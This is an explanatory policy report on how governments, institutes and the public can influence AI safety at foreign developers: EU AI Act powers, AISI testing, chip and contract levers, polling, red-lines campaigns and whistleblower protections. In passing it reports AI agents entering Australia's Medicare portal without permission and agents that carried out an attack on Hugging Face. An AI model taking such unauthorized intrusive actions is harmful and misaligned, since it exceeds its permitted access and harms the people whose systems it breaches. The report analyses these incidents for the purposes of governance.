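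The AI Office would normally begin by asking a developer for documents or information. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the developer faces a fine for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then call on the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

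A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, compared with the normal 15 days in California. It is vaguer about outside testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, notes that the code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. A binding request for information is most useful where the code is vague or a developer hasn't signed.

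Under the EU AI Act, officials may ask only for data strictly necessary to assess a risk, and they must protect trade secrets and source code. They may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Brazil or Kenya could therefore negotiate such an agreement and learn facts from the EU that they have no power to demand from a developer, although the EU would not be obliged to share them.

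The EU influences an American AI company's internal work mainly when the company wants to sell a model in Europe. The company must then assess the model's risks before launch, even if its staff do that work in California. But the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it has little effect on a model that never leaves the company. A restricted release like Mythos Preview is an intermediate case, because the Act can cover a model supplied to European businesses free of charge.

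A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation in a dispute largely about personal data. A company making this decision compares its European profits with the cost of complying. A safety report costs little next to those profits, but giving the design of an unreleased model to officials who might leak it could cost far more. The EU is therefore in a stronger position when it asks for test results than when it asks for trade secrets.

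Opposition from a developer's home government is harder to overcome. The order of 12 June covered every foreign national, so it would have barred the AI Office's evaluators too. The EU could fine a company for refusing access that the company's home government had forbidden, but the fine wouldn't give evaluators access to the model.

RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They have been more willing to give access to the UK's AISI, which can't punish them for what it finds. The AI Office can compel companies to answer questions, whereas AISI has to ask, but a company that fears a fine will probably have its lawyers check its answers first.

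### Testing skill

AISI's main asset is skill that developers lack or can't hire fast enough. If AISI finds a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, that changes the product more directly than a fine would a year later. A respected foreign tester can also help a company answer its critics. Anthropic listed AISI among the organisations that had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and cited their work when it defended the model against the US government.

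The American government also values this skill. On 23 July, three weeks after the ban ended, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Both institutes could contribute staff and tests, and neither needed the developer's permission.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national programme of evaluation and training would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which many medium-sized countries could afford. A small institute might do better to specialise, for example in testing whether safeguards work in Swahili or Tamil. Developers need such tests, and few institutes elsewhere have the staff to run them.

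### Machines, minerals and contracts

The most advanced chips require a machine that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, and most of the chips come from Taiwan. In principle, the Dutch government could refuse export licences until chip buyers accepted safety rules. Its best-known refusal came in 2019, when, after lobbying from Washington, it did not renew ASML's licence to send its most advanced machine to China. The Netherlands would find it harder to use this power against the United States, since the light source in these machines comes from San Diego.

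Withholding chipmaking machines is also a slow and blunt way to influence AI safety. Factories could keep using the machines they have, so developers might not notice a shortage for years, and the shortage would hurt careful and careless companies alike. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that companies will eventually get around any single point of control. The paper is about American limits on chips, but the argument applies to Dutch machines as well.

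*After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, a commentary in The Strategist, recommends investing in critical minerals and computing sites so that "other countries need us as much as we need them", which would give Australia leverage to secure access. Computing sites might also give a government some influence over safety. Norway and the United Arab Emirates host data centres linked to OpenAI's international programme. A host government controls planning permission and electricity, and could require the owner to declare its chips or accept inspections. Its position is stronger once the expensive chips are installed, because before construction the developer can still choose another country. However, a host that used this power might lose the next site to a country with easier terms.

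Customers have some power to keep services running. In 2025, when American tariffs had made Europeans nervous about relying on American technology, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, which RUSI cites as an effort to reassure Brussels. Microsoft made the promise because it didn't want to lose European customers, but it might lose the case, and it would probably have to obey the order in the meantime. Anthropic complied with the June directive immediately, even though it disagreed with it.

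A government that buys AI for its hospitals or tax office could write a contract that requires not only continuity of service but also notice when the supplier's agents enter government systems without permission. Such notice would have helped Australia learn sooner about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. Several small countries could use the same contract, so that a supplier that refused one of them would risk losing them all as customers.

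### Joining forces and calling meetings

The EU is the strongest case of joint action, because 27 governments enforce one law. Looser groups have achieved less. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, governments at the G7 meeting in Evian tried to negotiate a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI reports that the leaders and executives who met there did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. Even a successful scheme would have helped only its members, and Chatham House expected it to increase fears of a widening security gap among countries left out.

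Some countries have influence because others will attend their meetings. Norway hosted the negotiations that finished the land-mine treaty in 1997, and Finland hosted the signing of the Helsinki Accords in 1975. When the two countries launched the Call for Control in September 2026, they could recruit twenty countries without first persuading the United States or China. France used its G7 presidency to bring company executives together with heads of government. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, which gave France a public promise from both companies that the US government had not asked for.

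A country without leading AI companies can host talks between rivals, but the rivals' home governments still decide what they may offer each other. Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, has concentrated on bringing scientists together. In April 2025, it hosted researchers from both countries, including some from leading developers, who agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. They could agree partly because they could discuss how to test an unreleased model without disclosing one. A year later, a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff in Singapore and pressed for access to Mythos. The Strategist relays a New York Times report that White House officials "reacted with alarm".

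| Source of influence | Case | What it can reach | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU AI Act | Tests, safeguards and records for models sold in Europe | The company withholds the product, or its government forbids access |
| Testing skill | AISI's work on Fable 5 | Safeguards before release | The developer or its government stops cooperation |
| Supplies | Dutch licences for ASML | Future chip production | Dependence on American parts; slow effects |
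| Purchasing | Microsoft's promise to Europe | Service and contract terms | An order from the supplier's government |
| Convening | Paris Declaration | Public promises | The developer interprets them |

### Countries at the back of the queue

Lower-income countries have less of nearly everything in this table. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian technology analyst, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* that they get less warning of new dangers and less time to prepare, and that they have little say in what counts as harm or where a threshold lies.

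The choice of Glasswing partners illustrates the first disadvantage. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with that much reach is a sensible use of scarce access, but fewer than twenty countries have that many inhabitants. The national electricity company of a small African country could hardly qualify on its own, even if its failure would leave the whole country without power. Such a company still benefits when a large supplier repairs software they share, but it has to install the repair, and organisations with few technicians and old equipment will often be the last to do so.

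The second disadvantage affects even rules that sound neutral. Under California's law, a risk can qualify as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration, has an economy worth less than $10 billion a year. An attack that destroyed a tenth of its annual output but killed or injured few people would not meet the Californian definition. An international threshold could instead count damage as a share of national income, or the number of people who lose an essential service.

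Nugraha proposes that developing countries form a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" to bargain together, share warnings and plan for attacks that spread from one sector to another. The name recalls the countries that avoided joining either side in the Cold War. Members would still need information from developers or testing institutes, since they can't produce an early warning about a model that none of them has seen. They might do best to start by demanding prompt security warnings, which are easy to send and reveal little about how a model works.

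Many of these countries already use Chinese open-weight models, which they can adapt cheaply to local languages and run on their own computers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting American models pushes more countries towards Chinese ones and takes money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the ban damaged the United States' reputation as a reliable supplier. China gains soft power without having to persuade anyone that its safety rules are better, because its models are cheap and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

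### Access in return for keeping the rules

Countries that hold a technology can offer to share its benefits with those that accept rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. In 1990 its members added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out partly because of the cost, both joined within two years.

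The AI bargains made so far have had more to do with strategic alignment than with safety. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a very large computing campus. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a general system that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to advanced chips, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced limits. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration cancelled the system in May, before its main requirements took effect.

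In a safety agreement, a country could promise to secure the models it hosts, report incidents and protect confidential findings that others share with it. In return, the people who defend its banks and hospitals would get early use of restricted models, and its government would receive warnings, training and computing time. Glasswing already works a little like this, since organisations have to meet security requirements before they get access. The benefits must outweigh the burden of following the rules, and the supplier must be able to withhold those benefits from countries that don't comply.

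Recipients must also believe that access will continue if they keep their side of the agreement. The June ban weakened that belief because countries that had done nothing wrong lost access to the models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for their own cyber defenders, and remedies if access ends. These terms wouldn't stop a determined American president from cutting off access, but allies could cite them when they object.

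A larger weakness is that these bargains mostly bind countries with no frontier developer, which give up little by promising not to build a dangerous model. To affect what happens inside OpenAI or DeepSeek, the countries receiving benefits would have to ask for something in return, such as a right to hear about serious incidents or to see an independent evaluator's conclusions. They have the best chance of getting it if they ask together, before accepting the benefits.

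### Building a model at home

A country that trained its own frontier model wouldn't have to ask others for access. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Europe, though a US ally, spent billions building its own system, Galileo. RUSI reports that in 2026 a group of British companies announced that they would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

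Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly every country would waste its money by trying to build a leading model. They cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for such a model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and they expect single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the final runs for one new model a year would cost $1 billion, $2.4 billion and nearly $5.8 billion, or about $9.2 billion over three years, not counting failed experiments. The trend may slow, and some of their estimates of building costs come from a consultancy, but most governments could not afford this even if the estimates were much too high.

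| What a country might build | Rough cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power | The usual equipment for frontier work in 2026, without the staff or data |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | Nearly $40 billion | Computing on the scale that leading companies are building |
| Secure national computers running existing models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback if foreign access ends |
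| An open-weight model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million | Better service for local users |

Spending on AI also doesn't guarantee independence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Britain's largest public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws around 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 but still needs American chips.

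They recommend instead that a government store the weights of a good open-weight model as a fallback and keep enough computers to run it. Kimi K3 shows how useful this could be, and its limits. In British and American tests, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 advanced chips, so the weights are no help without the hardware. A country also can't assume that China will publish the next version.

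A domestic fallback model makes a government harder to threaten, and building one teaches engineers skills that the government could also use to test foreign models. But it doesn't reveal what American or Chinese companies keep secret. If a country did reach the frontier by itself, it would have its own model weights to protect and its own reasons for secrecy, and other countries would have one more developer whose unreleased models they couldn't see.

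## What can the public do about capabilities it cannot see?

A Kenyan worried about an unreleased American model has no vote in the country that regulates its developer and no right to see the test results. People abroad can still press the company as customers, through their own government, or through campaigners in the developer's home country. Employees who speak out can also help them.

### Four ways to reach a foreign company

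People need the least technical knowledge when they press their own government. Voters can ask it to obtain independent test results, or to require incident notices in its contracts, without knowing any model's capabilities, though they do need to know what the government has failed to do. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition launched before the New Delhi summit, asked governments to register large training runs and agree on joint sanctions. Anyone can check that the Call for Control, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration include neither.

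Campaigners whose own government won't listen can send information to allies abroad, who get their own governments or an international organisation to press the campaigners' government. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). After Argentina's military coup in 1976, for example, relatives of people who had disappeared got no answers from the junta. They gave testimony to foreign human rights groups, and the United States later cut military aid to Argentina.

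American campaigners who cannot persuade the federal government could take their case to Brussels, since EU law covers American models sold in Europe. Groups in other countries can work with allies in the United States, who can lobby their own representatives. State legislators may be more receptive than President Trump.

The boomerang pattern depends on evidence. Argentine families could testify because many had seen the arrests, but the victim of an AI agent may not know anything has happened, as with Australia's Medicare portal. Victims who do notice have evidence that the developer's critics at home lack, such as their own server logs.

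Published safety reports and grades give customers some basis for comparing companies. But customers can't boycott a model that isn't for sale, and most people have no subscription to cancel. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which a median of 57% had never tried AI. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried about it, compared with 80% of less frequent users, so a company's most valuable customers may be the least likely to leave. Large buyers such as hospitals and banks have more influence because they can negotiate terms.

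Employees already have the information that everyone else is missing, but they may break a contract by sharing it.

### What people say they want

Gallup asked people about their feelings, but other pollsters have asked about rules. The polling company Public First did so in a survey for Politico, which InfoCom reported. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, published by Social Europe, describes an earlier survey. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked specifically about international law.

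| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries | Is AI good enough already, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for the benefits? | 45–51% pause; 31–40% continue |
| Gallup with Microsoft | Published September 2026 | At least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries | How do you feel about AI? | 72% curious, happy or excited; 41% worried, sad or angry |
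| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Should international laws govern AI? | About three quarters said yes |
| Survey reported by Social Europe | Spring 2024 | 11 countries | Should an independent authority monitor and regulate generative AI? | From about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the UK |

These results are compatible, since someone can be excited about AI and still want a regulator. But campaigners in London or Paris shouldn't assume that everyone shares their worries. More than 90% of Gallup's respondents in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life, while 36% of Americans thought it mostly helpful.

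Poll results on the pace of AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five American polls from 2026, each worded differently, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Safety rules get more support than a pause does. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

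Poll respondents can support a safety standard without giving anything up. Public First came closer to testing a trade-off when it asked whether people would let their own country fall behind in AI for the sake of a safer approach. Majorities in several of the six countries said this was acceptable, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But among Trump's voters, almost half said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. This group favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, a gap probably within the margin of error for a group of that size.

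Even so, respondents did not have to weigh specific losses from falling behind, such as lower wages or later medical treatments. The 2024 survey suggests that such details matter, because support for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when respondents heard that AI would also create new jobs. An international agreement that also slowed rivals would make restraint less of a disadvantage, so people willing to fall behind alone should find it easier to support.

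### Red lines by the end of 2026

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Over 70 organisations also backed the call, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The campaigners suggested that states draft the red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, and a binding treaty follow.

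By 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, governments had announced no such agreement. The day before, the UN secretary-general had asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's target, and a framework for managing risks would not have to prohibit anything.

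The campaign has had more influence on meetings and vocabulary. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes how the non-profit, which helped present the call at the UN, built on it for a conference of over 140 officials and experts in London. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), for independent verification. He may have taken the term "red lines" from the campaign, but Chinese and Western researchers were using it earlier.

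The call's short text lists dangers such as engineered pandemics but doesn't define a single red line. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it left governments the hardest task, which is defining the lines. Compliance with even a well-defined line would be hard to check if the line covered a developer's internal work, such as letting a model redesign itself.

### A ban on superintelligence

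In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired American admiral Mike Mullen, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people later added their names.

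Neither the United States nor China has adopted such a ban. The most easily traced effect on companies is a small change in the safety grades that the institute itself gives them. Other groups have made similar demands. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a call for a moratorium on frontier AI in general.

Requiring scientific consensus before the ban is lifted would be useful when developers keep capabilities secret. Scientists can't agree that a system is safe if its developer withholds the evidence, so a company that wanted the ban lifted would have a reason to disclose more. At present, a developer can go ahead without convincing anyone outside the company that its system is safe.

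### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of the leading developers published an open letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at the letter's launch. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

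The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

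Six weeks later, in an essay with almost the same title, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. The letter may not have caused this, since he had signed it. But it showed each company that senior people at its rivals shared its concerns, which might make companies less afraid of holding back alone.

The US government has moved less. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The European response was warmer. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology were clear about its dangers, politicians should be too. She then invited the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace. She spoke days after Amodei's essay, so she was probably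 reacting more to that than to the July letter. Either way, insiders had persuaded a foreign government without giving it any secret data.

### What happens to employees who speak out

Employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, and some have also had to promise not to criticise their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign such a promise even though he expected to lose a large amount of equity. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

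In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

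California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. It bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no other law. An engineer with other duties who sees the same evidence has less protection. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still only a proposal in May 2026, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026). AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that some employees may qualify for whistleblower protection through the SEC, the US financial regulator, but advises them to consult a lawyer first. This protection is most likely to help if a company has misled its investors.

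The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in late 2025. The AI Office can investigate these reports and keeps the whistleblower informed. But Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that legal protection against retaliation would begin only in August 2026. EU law also protects people who reveal trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose a breach.

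Reporting to a foreign government is harder. American law protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't mention foreign officials. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco who sent test results to EU officials might lose a lawsuit in California even if European law protected them from one there. Some technical details may also fall under export controls, and revealing classified information to a foreign government is a serious crime.

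People should be able to use the Paris Declaration's confidential channels without fear of reprisals, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Encryption can hide a message, but the sender may still be easy to identify if only a few people know about an unreleased model. If twelve employees have seen a test result that leaks, the company has only twelve people to question. Laws against dismissal also don't prevent subtler punishments. News Anyway describes an unnamed safety researcher whose recruiter told her that several companies had "concerns" about her.

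The signatory governments could pay for independent legal advice in the employee's own country. They could also agree with California or the EU to pass on a warning without the employee's name. Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global* describes a private alternative, Psst, where AI workers anywhere can securely document and submit safety concerns. But a platform can't give workers legal rights that their country doesn't provide.

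Many employees will go to their managers first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign text, says its organisers expect insiders to raise most risks internally. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing rules so that staff can compare them. Publishing them would reveal nothing about a model. Employees still need an outside channel when managers do nothing.

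### Who decides what the public worries about?

Public pressure may be an unreliable guide because people may respond to vivid incidents more than to the largest risks. Public First polled people within a week of Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction, and two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The slow handover of research to AI systems produces no such headlines, though it may matter more. But majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent regulator in spring 2024, well before these events, so support for oversight doesn't depend on them. Regularly publishing near misses would also give people less dramatic evidence to judge by.

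Companies may also shape the debate. The signatories of the July letter asked the US government to develop tools, which requires little of their employers, and focused on dangers that only experts in frontier AI can assess. Social Europe considers this agenda too narrow because it leaves out jobs, military uses and who gets the profits. Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's later proposal as an American attempt to contain China.

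The public can't ignore developers, because developers have most of the facts. It can give more weight to warnings from people who gave something up to speak, such as Kokotajlo, and less to a company's request for rules it already meets. It can also ask developers to give independent evaluators the evidence behind their warnings.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the emphasis on global agreements. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to September's Call for Control by saying that politicians were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour, according to the Swiss financial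 site cash.ch.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement could begin sooner. It would also help with secrecy, because prosecutors can demand internal records that campaigners will never see. Hugging Face had reported the July attack to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But American hacking law generally requires intentional access, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that any employee intended what the agents did. The EU's AI Act hardly covers internal models, and enforcement in California or Brussels doesn't give Kenya a right to be told about an attack on its own hospitals. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate to fill these gaps, provided that they don't use the negotiations as an excuse to wait.
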